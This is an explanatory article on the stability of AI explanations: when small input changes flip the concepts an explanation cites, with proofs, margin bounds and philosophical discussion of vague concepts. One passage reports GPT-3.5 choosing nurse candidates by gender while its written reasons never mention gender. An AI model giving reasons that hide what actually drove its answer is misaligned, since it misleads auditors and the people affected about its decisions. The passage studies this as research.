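# Should a small change to the input be allowed to change which concepts an explanation cites?

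## What it means for an explanation to change the concepts it cites

An explanation of an AI model's output is information about why the model produced it. A lender's software may list the entries that counted most against an application, an image classifier may highlight part of an X-ray, and a language model may write out its reasons. Developers use explanations to find errors, and auditors use them to look for bias. Most explanations name only a few of the thousands of pixels, words or internal signals that a model may use. These are the concepts the explanation cites.

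*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, defines a concept as a distinct unit of information that people or models can recognise again in other contexts, such as "a dog" or "the colour red". Comparing different kinds of explanation requires a wider definition that also includes patches of an image and components of a network.

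A seemingly unimportant change to the input sometimes replaces the concepts an explanation cites. For example, swapping a word for its synonym may leave the model's answer the same but change the concepts cited to explain it. Whether that is a fault depends on what exactly changed.

### Scores and citations

In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) represent an explanation as a function E(f, x) of a model f and an input x. When the model is fixed, this function becomes the explanation map, E(x). The question is then how E(x) changes when x changes slightly.

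Most explanation maps work in two stages. The first gives every candidate concept a score. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (2022) defines attribution methods, a large family of explanations, in just this way: as functions that assign a list of scores to every input. The second stage selects what to cite, by keeping the concepts whose scores pass a cutoff. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, trace this second stage to the limits of human attention, since a reader can take in only a few features. If sᵢ(x) is the score of concept i and t is the cutoff, the set of cited concepts is

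C(x) = { i : sᵢ(x) ≥ t }.

Some explanations use a fixed threshold for t. Others cite the k highest scores, whatever their size, and then the cutoff lies somewhere between the last score that makes the list and the first that misses it. The midpoint is a convenient place to put it:

t(x) = ½ (s₍ₖ₎(x) + s₍ₖ₊₁₎(x)),

where s₍ₖ₎ is the k-th highest score. Scores can change by degrees. Citations cannot, because a concept is either on the list or off it.

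### An invented example

Suppose a moderation model flags an online comment as abusive, and its explanation scores four concepts and cites the top two. A user then replaces one word with a synonym, and the model still flags the comment. The numbers are invented.

| Concept | Score before | Cited before | Score after | Cited after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0.61 | yes | 0.61 | yes |
| Insult | 0.42 | yes | 0.40 | no |
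| Sarcasm | 0.40 | no | 0.42 | yes |
| Politics | 0.15 | no | 0.15 | no |

Two scores moved by 0.02 and the other two stayed where they were. The citation changed from threat and insult to threat and sarcasm, so half of the list is new. This is a flip, a change in the cited concepts between an input x and a slightly changed version x′:

C(x′) ≠ C(x), although d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

The distance d measures the size of the input change, and ε is the limit on what counts as small. Examples of small changes are faint pixel noise, one word replaced by a synonym, and a paraphrase. The tester has to set ε before the test, because otherwise anyone who dislikes a change in the cited concepts can dismiss it afterwards by saying the input change was too large.

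How close a concept stands to a flip depends on its margin, the distance between its score and the cutoff:

mᵢ(x) = | sᵢ(x) − t(x) |.

Before the swap, the cutoff was 0.41. Insult and sarcasm each had a margin of 0.01, threat had 0.20 and politics 0.26. The top two stay the same as long as every score moves by less than the smallest margin, but insult and sarcasm both moved by 0.02, twice that margin. Chen and colleagues track the same change by subtracting one feature's score from another's. The difference between insult and sarcasm went from 0.02 to −0.02, and the change of sign means they traded places.

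This flip depended on the cutoff as much as on the change in scores. With the same scores, an explanation that cited only the top concept would have named threat both times, and one that cited the top three would have named threat, insult and sarcasm both times.

In real explanations, a smaller numerical change can also replace more of the top features. Chen and colleagues compared two disturbed versions of one image explanation with the original. The numerically closer version shared only 36% of its top fifty features with the original, while the more distant version shared 92%. Common distance measures weigh every feature equally, so a shift that barely affects the total can still reorder the top of the list. Whether an explanation counts as stable therefore depends on which similarity measure the tester picks.

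### What four kinds of explanation cite

A saliency map scores each part of the input for its influence on the output. In the basic version, a pixel's score is the gradient, the rate at which the probability of the predicted class changes as that pixel changes. The cited concepts are the highest-scoring pixels or regions. After the scoring, someone selects them by choosing how many pixels to list or which colours to display. If nobody sets a rule, viewers pick them out by eye.

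A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network used to explain a model's internal activations. The model's individual units often respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them poorly suited to explanation, so the SAE is trained to rewrite the activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. The features with non-zero values on a given input form the active set, and these are the cited concepts. Researchers name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. Barez and colleagues describe two ways of selecting features within the SAE. One design keeps the k largest values, with k commonly between 32 and 150, and another keeps every feature whose value exceeds a threshold learned for that feature. Designs differ in how abruptly a feature's value drops to zero near its cutoff.

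A circuit is a subgraph of the model's components and connections that reproduces most of one behaviour, and those components and connections are what the explanation cites. One automated method, ACDC, replaces the signal on each connection in turn with a reference signal and discards the connection if the model's performance changes by less than a preset threshold. An attribution graph similarly describes how the model produces one output on one prompt, with SAE-like features as its nodes. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave a small language model the words "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". The graph showed three main paths to that output, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group"; "National" had minimal influence. The researchers first select what to cite by pruning the graph. They keep the nodes that carry roughly 80%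 of the influence on the output, then the connections that carry roughly 98% of what remains, and they call these thresholds arbitrary. Hundreds of nodes often survive, so the researchers make a second selection when they group similar features into labelled boxes for the simplified diagrams.

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. As an explanation, it cites the reasons it presents as having influenced that answer. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, point out that readers also infer that anything left out played no part. The model selects what to cite as it writes, without listing scores or stating a cutoff, so Matton and colleagues had a second language model read each explanation and judge which concepts it treated as influential. The text also varies from run to run. When they asked GPT-3.5 a hundred times which of two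 candidates was better qualified as a nurse, its explanations cited traits and skills 85% of the time and age 62% of the time. Age would therefore appear in some explanations and not others even with no change to the input, so a difference between two single runs may be chance.

### Continuity and the Lipschitz constant

An explanation map is continuous at an input if the explanation changes as little as one likes once the input change is small enough. Formally, for every tolerance η > 0 there is a distance δ > 0 such that

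‖x′ − x‖ < δ implies ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ < η.

The tutorial *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) puts continuity first among the desirable properties of an explanation, on the assumption that the model's output is continuous. The idea has spread beyond saliency maps. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists nineteen works that measure some version of continuity and judges that it transfers to most other types of explanation.

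The tutorial's example is a model that returns the larger of two numbers, max(x₁, x₂). Its output is continuous, but its gradient, which supplies the scores, jumps from (1, 0) when x₁ is larger to (0, 1) when x₂ is larger. At the input (0.501, 0.500) the explanation credits only the first number, and at (0.500, 0.501) it credits only the second, though the output is 0.501 both times. In the moderation example, the scores changed gradually and the cutoff made the citations change abruptly, whereas here the scores themselves jump before any cutoff applies. A different scoring method, which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs, gives a smooth transition on the same model, so the jump comes from the gradient method. Smooth scores still do not make the list of citations smooth, since Turnbull and Čevora (2023) argue in *Instability of computer vision models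 is a necessary result of the task* that any sorting of a continuous range of inputs into separate labels has unstable points.

Continuity is a yes-or-no property. The Lipschitz constant turns it into a quantity, the largest ratio of change in the explanation to change in the input:

L(x) = max ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖, over all x′ ≠ x within a distance r of x.

If L is 3, the explanation moves at most three times as far as the input. Where the explanation jumps, the ratio of its change to the input's change grows without limit, so no finite L exists. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, restrict the comparison to nearby inputs, as in this formula, because nobody expects very different inputs to share an explanation. They use L to rank methods and don't name a correct value for it. The largest change in the explanation within distance r is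 a simpler but weaker measure. As Subhash and colleagues observe, an explanation can stay under a cap on this measure and still change abruptly.

The smallest possible edit to a text is one character or one word, so any explanation of a text trivially satisfies the formal definition of continuity. For discrete inputs like text, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compute the same ratio over a finite set of neighbouring examples. If the synonym swap in the moderation example counts as a change of size 1, the ratio for the scores is about 0.028, a small value that does not show that a citation changed.

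### Faithfulness

Both of these measures compare one explanation with another. Faithfulness compares an explanation with the model: it is the degree to which the explanation reports what the model actually computed. For written reasons, Matton and colleagues define it as a correlation across the concepts in a question,

F(x) = corr( CE(x), EE(x) ).

The causal effect (CE) of a concept is how much the model's distribution of answers shifts when only that concept in the question changes. The explanation-implied effect (EE) is how often the model's explanations cite the concept as influential, averaged over the original question and its altered versions. A correlation near 1 between CE and EE means that the concepts the explanations cite most often are the ones that affect the answers most.

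The nurse question shows that explanations can be stable without being faithful. GPT-3.5 preferred the woman in 74% of trials. When Matton and colleagues swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, the model preferred the other candidate, now the woman, in 70%. None of the explanations mentioned gender before or after the swap, so they were stable on that point but omitted what drove the answer. Conversely, if a model's behaviour changes quickly, a faithful explanation of it may have to change quickly too.

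### Two positions, and who has to choose

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola hold that similar inputs should not lead to substantially different explanations. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* argues instead that where the model itself behaves discontinuously, a faithful explanation should reflect the discontinuity, whatever the user expected to see.

An auditor has to choose between them because an audit covers only a sample of cases. Subhash and colleagues note that users often assume an explanation for one input also applies to similar-looking inputs. An auditor who finds "threat and insult" in the sample will expect it in the near-copies outside the sample. A developer who sees the flip needs to know whether to repair the model, the scoring method, the cutoff or nothing.

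A person whose comment the model flagged has to respond to the concepts the explanation cites. That person may prepare a case against "insult" and then learn that the explanation for an almost identical comment cited "sarcasm". *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026), which deals with how people can challenge automated decisions, applies the underlying expectation to the decisions themselves and states that people with very similar features should receive the same one. It also allows for exceptions, since a lender can be right to treat two otherwise identical loan applicants differently when one is 17 and the other 18.

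## Working out which flips no method can avoid

Requiring similar inputs to get similar explanations has a mathematical limit. If an explanation is a list of concepts, and not every input gets the same list, then some nearly identical inputs must get different lists, whatever the model or scoring method. Other limits apply to explanations that tell people how to change a decision, and to explanations of models whose own output changes abruptly. But for an input well away from the point where the list changes, a tester can calculate how large a change is certain to leave the list the same.

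### Why a list of concepts has to change abruptly

Suppose an explanation cites the left lung on one X-ray and the right lung on another, and someone gradually fades the first image into the second. The list of cited concepts starts as "left lung" and ends as "right lung". It may pass through other lists, such as "both lungs", but a list cannot change gradually into another, so it must switch at some point in the fade. Images on either side of that point can be arbitrarily similar and still get different lists.

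To prove this, let x and y be two inputs with different lists of cited concepts, C(x) = A and C(y) = B, and suppose the citation map C is continuous.

1. Measure the distance between two lists by counting the concepts that appear on only one of them. Two different lists are then at least 1 apart.
2. Apply the definition of continuity with a tolerance of ½. Around every input there is a small region in which the list moves by less than ½, which means that it does not change at all.
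3. Walk in a straight line from x to y, and let p be the point where the unbroken stretch of inputs with list A ends.
4. By step 2, the list is constant in a small region around p. That region overlaps the stretch where the list is A, so the list is also A at p and for a little way beyond it.
5. If p lies before y, this contradicts the choice of p as the end of the stretch. If p is y, then C(y) = A, which contradicts C(y) = B.

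A continuous citation map therefore cites the same concepts for every input, so any method that cites different concepts for different inputs must flip somewhere under a change of at most ε, however small ε is. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) has a shorter proof for classifiers. If a continuous classifier used two labels, the inputs with each label would form an open set, but a connected space can't be split into disjoint, non-empty open sets. Turnbull and Čevora use the same argument for image classifiers.

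The argument applies when the explanation assigns exactly one list of concepts to each input and the input space is connected, meaning all in one piece. The first condition excludes a chain of thought that varies from run to run. The proof doesn't depend on the model, so even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly smooth model has flips.

The inputs that people submit may fall into separate clusters. An explanation could then cite the same concepts throughout each cluster and change them only in the gaps between clusters, where no real input lies. The argument does not apply to scores, and Turnbull and Čevora make the same exception for classifiers that output a probability instead of a label.

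### How many inputs lie near a boundary

A flip somewhere in the input space may never affect anyone. Turnbull and Čevora distinguish formal instability, where inputs with different labels lie arbitrarily close together, from computational instability, where the change must exceed some minimum resolution. They consider neither a problem as long as a random input is unlikely to be unstable.

They also argue that this becomes easier to achieve as image resolution rises. They consider a ball of radius ε around a point near a boundary. Shifting, rotating or reflecting an image should not change its label, so each such point has copies elsewhere in the input space. For an image with k pixel values, the number of copies grows only like k², while the volume of the ball shrinks much faster. In 100 dimensions, a ball of radius 1 has a volume of about 10⁻⁴⁰, so 10,000 copies have a total volume of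 only about 10⁻³⁶.

But a boundary is a surface, and it contains far more points than the copies of a single point. Turnbull and Čevora acknowledge this but still reason from the single ball. That reasoning fails for a simple classifier that labels an image "bright" if its average pixel value exceeds ½ and "dark" otherwise. Suppose every pixel value is drawn at random between 0 and 1. Two random colour images of 224 by 224 pixels are typically about 158 apart, yet half of all such images lie within 0.2 of the boundary. Changing every value by 0.0005, about an eighth of one brightness step in an ordinary image file, is enough to relabel them. At higher resolutions, half of the images still lie within 0.2 of the boundary. Real photographs vary much more in average brightness than these random images, so fewer of them would lie this close, but only measurement on real data can establish how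 many.

Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, propose a suitable measure, class stability, which is the average distance from an input to the nearest boundary:

S(f) = E[ h(x) ], where h(x) is the distance from x to the nearest input with a different label.

Their theorem links this average to model size. For a classifier with p parameters that fits n noisy training examples in d dimensions almost perfectly, S is at most on the order of √(p/(nd)). A model with about as many parameters as examples must therefore have most of its inputs close to a boundary, and a large average distance requires about d times as many parameters. The theorem assumes isoperimetry, a condition on how the data are spread out that Gaussian data satisfy. In their experiments on small image datasets, wider networks were more stable.

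A rule that either cites a concept or omits it is a two-label classifier, so class stability can measure how close inputs are to a flip. The theorem is harder to apply, because it concerns classifiers fitted to noisy labels and most explanation methods are not fitted to labels.

### Chains of edits in text

For text, where continuity is trivial, the proof above has nothing to contradict. A counting argument takes its place.

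Suppose n single edits turn text t₀ into text tₙ, passing through t₁, t₂ and so on, and let D be the distance between the first and last citations. The triangle inequality says that a direct route is never longer than a detour:

D ≤ d(C(t₀), C(t₁)) + d(C(t₁), C(t₂)) + … + d(C(tₙ₋₁), C(tₙ)).

The right-hand side has n terms. If all of them were smaller than D/n, they would add up to less than D, so at least one edit changes the citations by D/n or more.

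For example, let D be the number of concepts that the second explanation replaces, and n the number of edits between the two comments. Suppose the comments are two edits apart and their explanations cite five concepts each, with none in common. Then D/n is 2.5, and since an edit can't replace half a concept, at least one of the edits replaces three or more. If the comments are fifty edits apart, D/n is 0.1, and we can conclude only that some edit replaces at least one concept. The argument is informative when there are few edits and the two explanations cite very different concepts.

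The argument applies to any model and any method, provided the method explains every text along the way. "I will kiss you" and "I will kill you" are two character edits apart, and the text between them contains the non-word "kils" or "kisl". If the explanation cites affection for the first text and threat for the last, at least one of the two edits must flip it, and either edit involves a misspelling that few people would submit. A tester who allows only synonyms and paraphrases may need a much longer chain of edits, or may find that none exists. Edit count is also a poor measure of change in meaning, since two character edits are enough here to turn affection into a threat.

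The same counting argument applies to digital images. An ordinary image file stores each pixel value as one of 256 levels, so the possible inputs are separate points and the connectedness proof is an idealisation. But a chain of one-level changes connects any two such images, so if their explanations cite different concepts, at least one step along the chain changes the cited concepts by altering a single pixel by one level.

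### How far an input can move safely

These arguments establish that flips exist without locating them. The margin locates them in reverse, by marking out a region that contains none.

Suppose each score has Lipschitz constant L, so that an input change of size r moves it by at most Lr. Let m be the gap at the cutoff, the lowest cited score minus the highest uncited one. In the worst case the lowest cited score falls by Lr while the highest uncited score rises by Lr, and together they close the gap by 2Lr. The order cannot reverse while 2Lr is less than m. No change smaller than

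r = m / (2L)

can therefore flip the citations.

In the moderation example, the synonym swap counted as a change of size 1 and moved two scores by 0.02, so L is at least 0.02. The gap between insult and sarcasm was also 0.02, and the safe radius is at most 0.02 / 0.04 = 0.5. That is half a swap, which for text means no guarantee at all, and the one swap that the user made did flip the citations. If L is exactly 0.02, the radius depends strongly on how many concepts the explanation cites:

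| Concepts cited | Gap at the cutoff | Safe radius | Swaps certain to be harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top one | 0.19 | 4.75 | 4 |
| Top two | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Top three | 0.25 | 6.25 | 6 |

A single observed swap gives only a lower limit on L. Another synonym might move a score by 0.05, which would shrink the radii in the table to two-fifths of their size. A guarantee needs an upper limit on L that holds for every input within the radius.

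*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of work on the corresponding guarantee for a classifier's label. The factor in the denominator depends on how one measures movement in the scores. With ordinary Euclidean distance it is √2 instead of 2, because L then limits the scores' combined movement, so they cannot all move by the full amount. In the moderation example, L measured this way is about 0.028, and the radius is again 0.5.

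The same calculation applies whenever a method selects the top k. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, scores its many subnetworks, called experts, and sends each piece of text to the few that score highest. In *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), the gap between the k-th highest score and the next determines whether a small error changes the choice. An error too small to change the experts for one piece of text can therefore change them for another with a smaller gap.

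*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) calculates how many character edits a text classifier's label is guaranteed to withstand, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. The method bounds how much one edit can change the difference between two class scores, divides the current difference by that bound, and rounds down. Even though the classifiers were trained to keep the bound small, only 38.8% of the news articles tested were both classified correctly and guaranteed to keep their label under any single edit. For any two edits, the figure fell to 13.9%.

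Finding L is usually the hard part. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers gives a valid upper limit, but Brau and colleagues call it overly pessimistic, and an L that is ten times too large makes the radius ten times too small. The attention layers in language models have no finite constant over all possible inputs. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that they do have one on inputs of limited size, which real text inputs are. Gradient scores can be worse because they can jump, as they do for max(x₁, x₂) where x₁ = x₂, and no finite L exists near a jump.

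Even with a valid L, the required gap can be far too large to be of practical use. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) applied this kind of bound to saliency maps that average over noisy copies of an image. One version of the bound needed a gap of at least 0.79 between scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

The radius guarantees that there is no flip inside it, but there may or may not be one outside it. A tester should also report m/L and not L alone, because multiplying every score by ten makes L ten times larger without changing any citation. Von Berg and colleagues reject L as a measure of a classifier's boundaries for this reason. A large radius also doesn't make an explanation right. Brau and colleagues make this point about labels, noting that a model that is confidently wrong at an input remains confidently wrong throughout the guaranteed region.

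### Explanations that tell people what to change

Continuous scores avoid the difficulty described so far, which comes from lists. But they also have problems when an explanation has to tell people how to get a different decision. Researchers call the ability to change a decision "recourse".

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, treat an attribution φ(x) as an arrow that shows a person at x, who can move at most a distance δ, which way to move. The attribution is recourse sensitive if the arrow points towards a move that achieves the person's goal whenever such a move is within reach. The arrow's length doesn't matter, and where no move within reach succeeds, it may point anywhere or be zero. This requirement is easy to meet on its own, but Fokkema and colleagues prove that for some continuous models, no continuous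 attribution can meet it.

A one-dimensional example shows why. Let the model be f(x) = x², and suppose the person needs an output of at least 1 and can move x by at most 1. The person succeeds by reaching any x that is 1 or above, or −1 or below.

- From x = 0.1, the point 1 is 0.9 away and within reach, while −1 is 1.1 away and out of reach. The same holds for every starting point between 0 and 1, so there the attribution has to be positive.
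- From x = −0.1, only −1 is within reach. For every starting point between −1 and 0 the attribution has to be negative.
- A continuous attribution that is negative just left of zero and positive just right of it has to equal zero at zero.
- At x = 0 the person can reach both 1 and −1. Recourse is possible, so the arrow has to point one way or the other, and zero is not an allowed answer.

The two requirements conflict when people in the middle can succeed by moving in either direction, which depends on how far they can move. If the person can move 1.2, both directions work from anywhere between −0.2 and 0.2. The attribution still has to change sign somewhere in that interval but cannot be zero there, so it cannot be continuous. If the person can move only 0.8, neither direction works between −0.2 and 0.2. The attribution may then be zero there, and the continuous choice φ(x) = x satisfies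 both requirements.

Existing methods lack either continuity or guaranteed recourse. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, which gives 2x for this model. This is continuous, but it gives the person at zero no direction. A counterfactual explanation, which points to the nearest input that succeeds, always provides recourse where recourse exists, but here it jumps from −1 to 1 as x passes zero.

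Fokkema and colleagues also give a practical example, based on one author's attempts to get a photo accepted for a Dutch railway card. An automated check accepts a photo only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness, measured by squaring the difference between their average pixel values. This is x² again, with x as the difference. When the two were equally bright, the check rejected the photo, and darkening the background would have made it acceptable. But the saliency maps from SmoothGrad and three other well-known methods were flat, so none showed the user what to change.

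The theorem's assumptions are mild. The person's satisfaction must depend only on the model's output before and after the move. There must be some output at which the person is not already satisfied but could improve enough to become so. The input space must also contain a straight line longer than δ along which the person may move. Under these assumptions, a problematic continuous model always exists. The theorem doesn't prove that every model is problematic, although Fokkema and colleagues expect trouble in most non-trivial models in use.

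They also identify models for which these flips can be avoided. Suppose the person wants a particular label, and the inputs with that label form a convex set, meaning that the set contains the straight line between any two of its points. Then every input has a single nearest point in the set, and an arrow towards that point changes continuously with the input. Linear classifiers meet this condition, but the model x² does not, because its inputs with the wanted label lie in two separate pieces. A method can also avoid the theorem's limit by returning the whole set of directions that work instead of one.

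Fokkema and colleagues give an exact condition for explanations that cite a single feature to change. It concerns people who don't have the decision they want but could get it by changing one feature. A continuous attribution exists only if these people can be sorted into groups, one for each feature and direction of change, so that everyone in a group can succeed by making that group's change and no two groups touch. The advice has to flip where applicants who should raise their income border directly on those who should reduce their debts.

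The theorem applies only to explanations meant to provide recourse. An explanation that only reports what the model computed can be continuous on x², as the gradient 2x is. The theorem also concerns a fixed model and a changing input. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a similar-sounding conflict between faithfulness and stability, but it defines stability as several equally good models giving the same ranking of closely related features, so its result does not apply to flips.

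### Models whose output jumps

The model x² is smooth. If the model's own output jumps, a more direct argument applies, which Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) set out in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* They call an explanation locally faithful at x if, for some constant c > 0 and every x′ close to x,

d(E(x), E(x′)) ≥ c ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖.

The inequality requires the explanation to change at least in proportion to the output. Suppose that f is discontinuous at x. Then there are inputs arbitrarily close to x whose outputs differ from f(x) by at least some fixed positive amount η. By the inequality, their explanations differ from E(x) by at least cη, so the explanation is unstable at x.

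Many current models are discontinuous. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) shows that choosing the top k experts makes a mixture-of-experts model discontinuous wherever experts tie for the last place. It also proves that an input drifting at random through the continuous space in which the model represents it eventually reaches such a point. Nothing is formally discontinuous when the text itself changes, but the inequality still implies that if one edit changes the output a lot, a locally faithful explanation has to change in proportion.

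Sengupta and colleagues do not conclude that stable explanations are impossible in general. Developers can smooth the model, or testers can measure stability away from the jumps.

Their definition of faithfulness is more open to doubt than the proof. The gradient of a linear model f(x) = w·x is w at every input. It describes the model completely, but as an explanation it fails the definition because it stays the same when the output changes. Short lists of concepts fail too, since a score can slip from 0.91 to 0.90 without any change in which concepts the explanation cites. The proof uses the inequality only across the jump, so it requires only the weaker assumption that the explanation changes by some minimum amount when the output jumps.

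Even that weaker assumption does not always hold for citations. For the loan applicants aged 17 and 18, the decision jumps at the eighteenth birthday, but an explanation that cites age is faithful on both sides. The score for age may change from strongly negative to strongly positive, as one would expect from the theorem, while the cited concept stays the same. A jump in the output forces a flip in the citations only if different concepts are responsible for the decision on each side.

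## Deciding whether a flip reports a real boundary or misleads the reader

Any method that cites different concepts for different inputs has to flip somewhere, so a flip doesn't by itself show a fault. Some people defend flips as accurate, because an explanation should change when the model switches from one concept to another. Others object that people read explanations to predict further cases, and that a flip right next to the case they read makes those predictions wrong. Which side is right about a given flip depends on what changes there and on what the reader wants the explanation for.

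### The argument from discrete concepts

The defence of flips runs as follows.

1. Some concepts have sharp boundaries. A person is either under 18 or not.
2. Some models switch between distinct computations, using certain concepts on one side of a boundary and different ones on the other.
3. A faithful explanation reports what the model computed for the input in question.
4. Therefore, where a model switches, a faithful explanation cites different concepts on the two sides, however close together the inputs are.

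Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, illustrate this with a decision tree, a model that runs a series of tests on an input, with each result determining the next test. Their tree first compares the input's second feature with a threshold of 3. Two inputs are identical except that this feature is 2.99 in one and 3.01 in the other. The tree sends them down different branches, where it is likely to use entirely different features. An explanation that gave both inputs the same reasons would then be wrong about at least one of them.

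Suppose the feature is how many years a loan applicant has held a bank account. The lender's tree checks income if the account is less than three years old, and missed payments if it is older. The two applicants opened their accounts about a week apart, and the tree declines both. A faithful explanation cites account age and income for one applicant, and account age and missed payments for the other.

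Both explanations should cite account age, because both computations start with it. If one cited only income and the other only missed payments, a reader could tell that the model had used different factors for the two applicants but not why. A reader who knows about the three-year threshold can see why two similar people received different reasons and can work out which reasons will apply to a third.

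The conclusion doesn't depend on the claim about sharp concepts, because the explanation has to change at three years even though that is just a number the tree learned in training. The claim does affect whether a reader should accept the switch as reasonable. Most people would accept a switch at age 18 more readily than one at three years of banking.

### Whether concepts have sharp boundaries

"Under 18" and "even number" have sharp boundaries because people defined them that way. The boundary of "insult" is less clear. If someone softens an abusive comment one word at a time until it is polite, no single change seems to end the insult. Philosophers call this a sorites puzzle, after the Greek word for a heap. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet removing enough of them does.

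Psychologists have found that people treat many categories as a matter of degree. Eleanor Rosch (1975), in *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories*, asked students to rate how good an example each item was of categories such as furniture and fruit. The students largely agreed that a chair is a much better example of furniture than a telephone. One interpretation is that people organise a concept around a prototype, or best example, and that other things belong to the concept to varying degrees. If "insult" works like this, a slightly milder comment should get an explanation that relies slightly less on insult, and a list that drops the concept exaggerates the change.

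But graded ratings don't prove graded membership. In *What Some Concepts Might Not Be*, Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) found that participants rated 3 as a better odd number than 447, although both are simply odd. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) provide better evidence of unclear boundaries in *Natural Categories: Well Defined or Fuzzy Sets?* Their participants disagreed with one another about borderline members of everyday categories, and often contradicted their own answers weeks later.

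Peter Gärdenfors (2000), in *Conceptual Spaces*, combines graded similarity with sharp boundaries. He treats a concept as a region in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as hue and brightness. If concept i has a prototype pᵢ, and every point belongs to the concept with the nearest prototype, then the region for concept i is

Rᵢ = { x : ‖x − pᵢ‖ ≤ ‖x − pⱼ‖ for every other concept j }.

Similarity to a prototype changes smoothly across the space, but the rule of assigning each point to its most similar prototype still creates sharp borders. A shade just on the red side of the border between red and orange is almost as close to the orange prototype as to the red one. The rule works like an explanation that cites only its top-scoring concept, however small that concept's lead. A flip at such a border is correct under the rule, but the reader learns very little from it because the colour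 has hardly changed. Douven, Decock and colleagues (2013), in *Vagueness: A Conceptual Spaces Approach*, allow a concept to have many equally good prototypes. Each choice of prototypes puts the border in a slightly different place, and together these borders form a band of unclear cases.

The philosophical theory most favourable to discrete concepts is epistemicism, which Timothy Williamson (1994) defends in *Vagueness*. Epistemicists hold that vague words have sharp boundaries, but that speakers cannot know where they are. On this theory, one particular word did make the softened comment stop being insulting. Williamson explains this ignorance by arguing that knowledge requires a margin for error, so people can know that a comment is insulting only if the comments they cannot tell apart from it are insulting too. Close to the boundary, some of those comments are not insulting, so people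 cannot know that the original one is.

Epistemicism therefore supports the claim that concepts have sharp boundaries, but it is little help in defending any particular flip. A developer who says that the flip between two nearly identical comments marks exactly where "insult" stops applying is claiming something that, according to the theory, nobody can know. For "insult", "sarcasm" and most other everyday concepts, the developer has to defend a flip by pointing to what the model does.

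### Three kinds of boundary

A flip can occur at a boundary in the concept, in the model or in the explanation method.

| Boundary | Example | What changes there | Does the argument justify a flip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the concept | The age of 18 | Whether the concept applies | Yes, if the model uses the concept |
| In the model | The tree's split at three years | Which features the model uses | Yes |
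| In the explanation method | The cutoff between second and third place | Which concepts make the list | No |

An explanation cannot truthfully cite "the applicant is a minor" for someone who is 18, so a flip at that age is justified if the model uses that concept. But a model trained on messy data might switch at 18.3 years, or change its behaviour gradually between 16 and 20. A faithful explanation then has to describe what the model does, and the mismatch with the legal age is an error for the developer to fix.

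The flip in the moderation example happened at the method's cutoff, and it would have disappeared if the explanation had cited three concepts instead of two. Nothing about the model or the meaning of "insult" is a reason to stop at two. The argument from discrete concepts doesn't support flips of this kind, because it assumes nothing about how many concepts an explanation should cite. Defending them requires a different argument, such as one based on the reader's limited attention.

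It can be hard to tell from the outside which kind of boundary caused a flip. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) describes three neighbouring inputs with very different explanations. One pair's explanations seem to differ because the inputs lie near different borders between classes, and another pair's because the classifier is erratic in that area. The explanation's Lipschitz constant would be large in both cases, and also if the explanation method were at fault. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) adds two more possible causes. Some methods use random sampling and can give different explanations for the same input. Readers may also expect matching explanations for two inputs that seem similar to them but that the model treats as unrelated.

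To help narrow down the cause of a flip, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, compare the change in the explanation with the changes in the input, the model's output and its internal representation of the input. If a synonym swap barely affects the representation but replaces half of the cited concepts, the explanation method probably caused the flip. If the representation also changes sharply, the model may have switched to a different way of reaching its output. The output alone can't show which happened, since the lender's tree declined both applicants for different reasons. An internal change isn't conclusive either, because two different circuits can compute the same thing.

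Some flips also depend on what the method measures. For the model max(x₁, x₂), the gradient shows which number would affect the output if it changed a little, and that number does switch where the two are equal. The method that divides the output between the inputs measures something different, and its result changes smoothly. Both describe the model correctly, so we need to know what the reader wanted to find out before calling the jump a real boundary or an artefact.

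### Generalising from a few cases

One argument against flips is that they can mislead auditors, who expect the explanations in their sample to hold for near-copies outside it. Zhou and colleagues point out that people who study explanations of single cases nearly always want to learn something general, such as whether a model relies on gender or on an accidental pattern in its training data. If the explanation changes for a near-copy of a sampled case, the auditor's general conclusion fails where there was most reason to rely on it.

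*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) describes this kind of inference formally. After seeing an input, the model's output and the explanation, a reader forms a mental model h. For a new input x′, h(x′) is either the output the reader now expects or ⊥, meaning that the reader can't tell. A good explanation is general, so that readers can form expectations about inputs they have not seen, and precise, so that those expectations match what the model does. An unexpected switch can reduce precision. Making the explanation less general can prevent this. For example, "For accounts under three years old, low income counts against the applicant" gives readers no expectations about older accounts that could turn out to be false.

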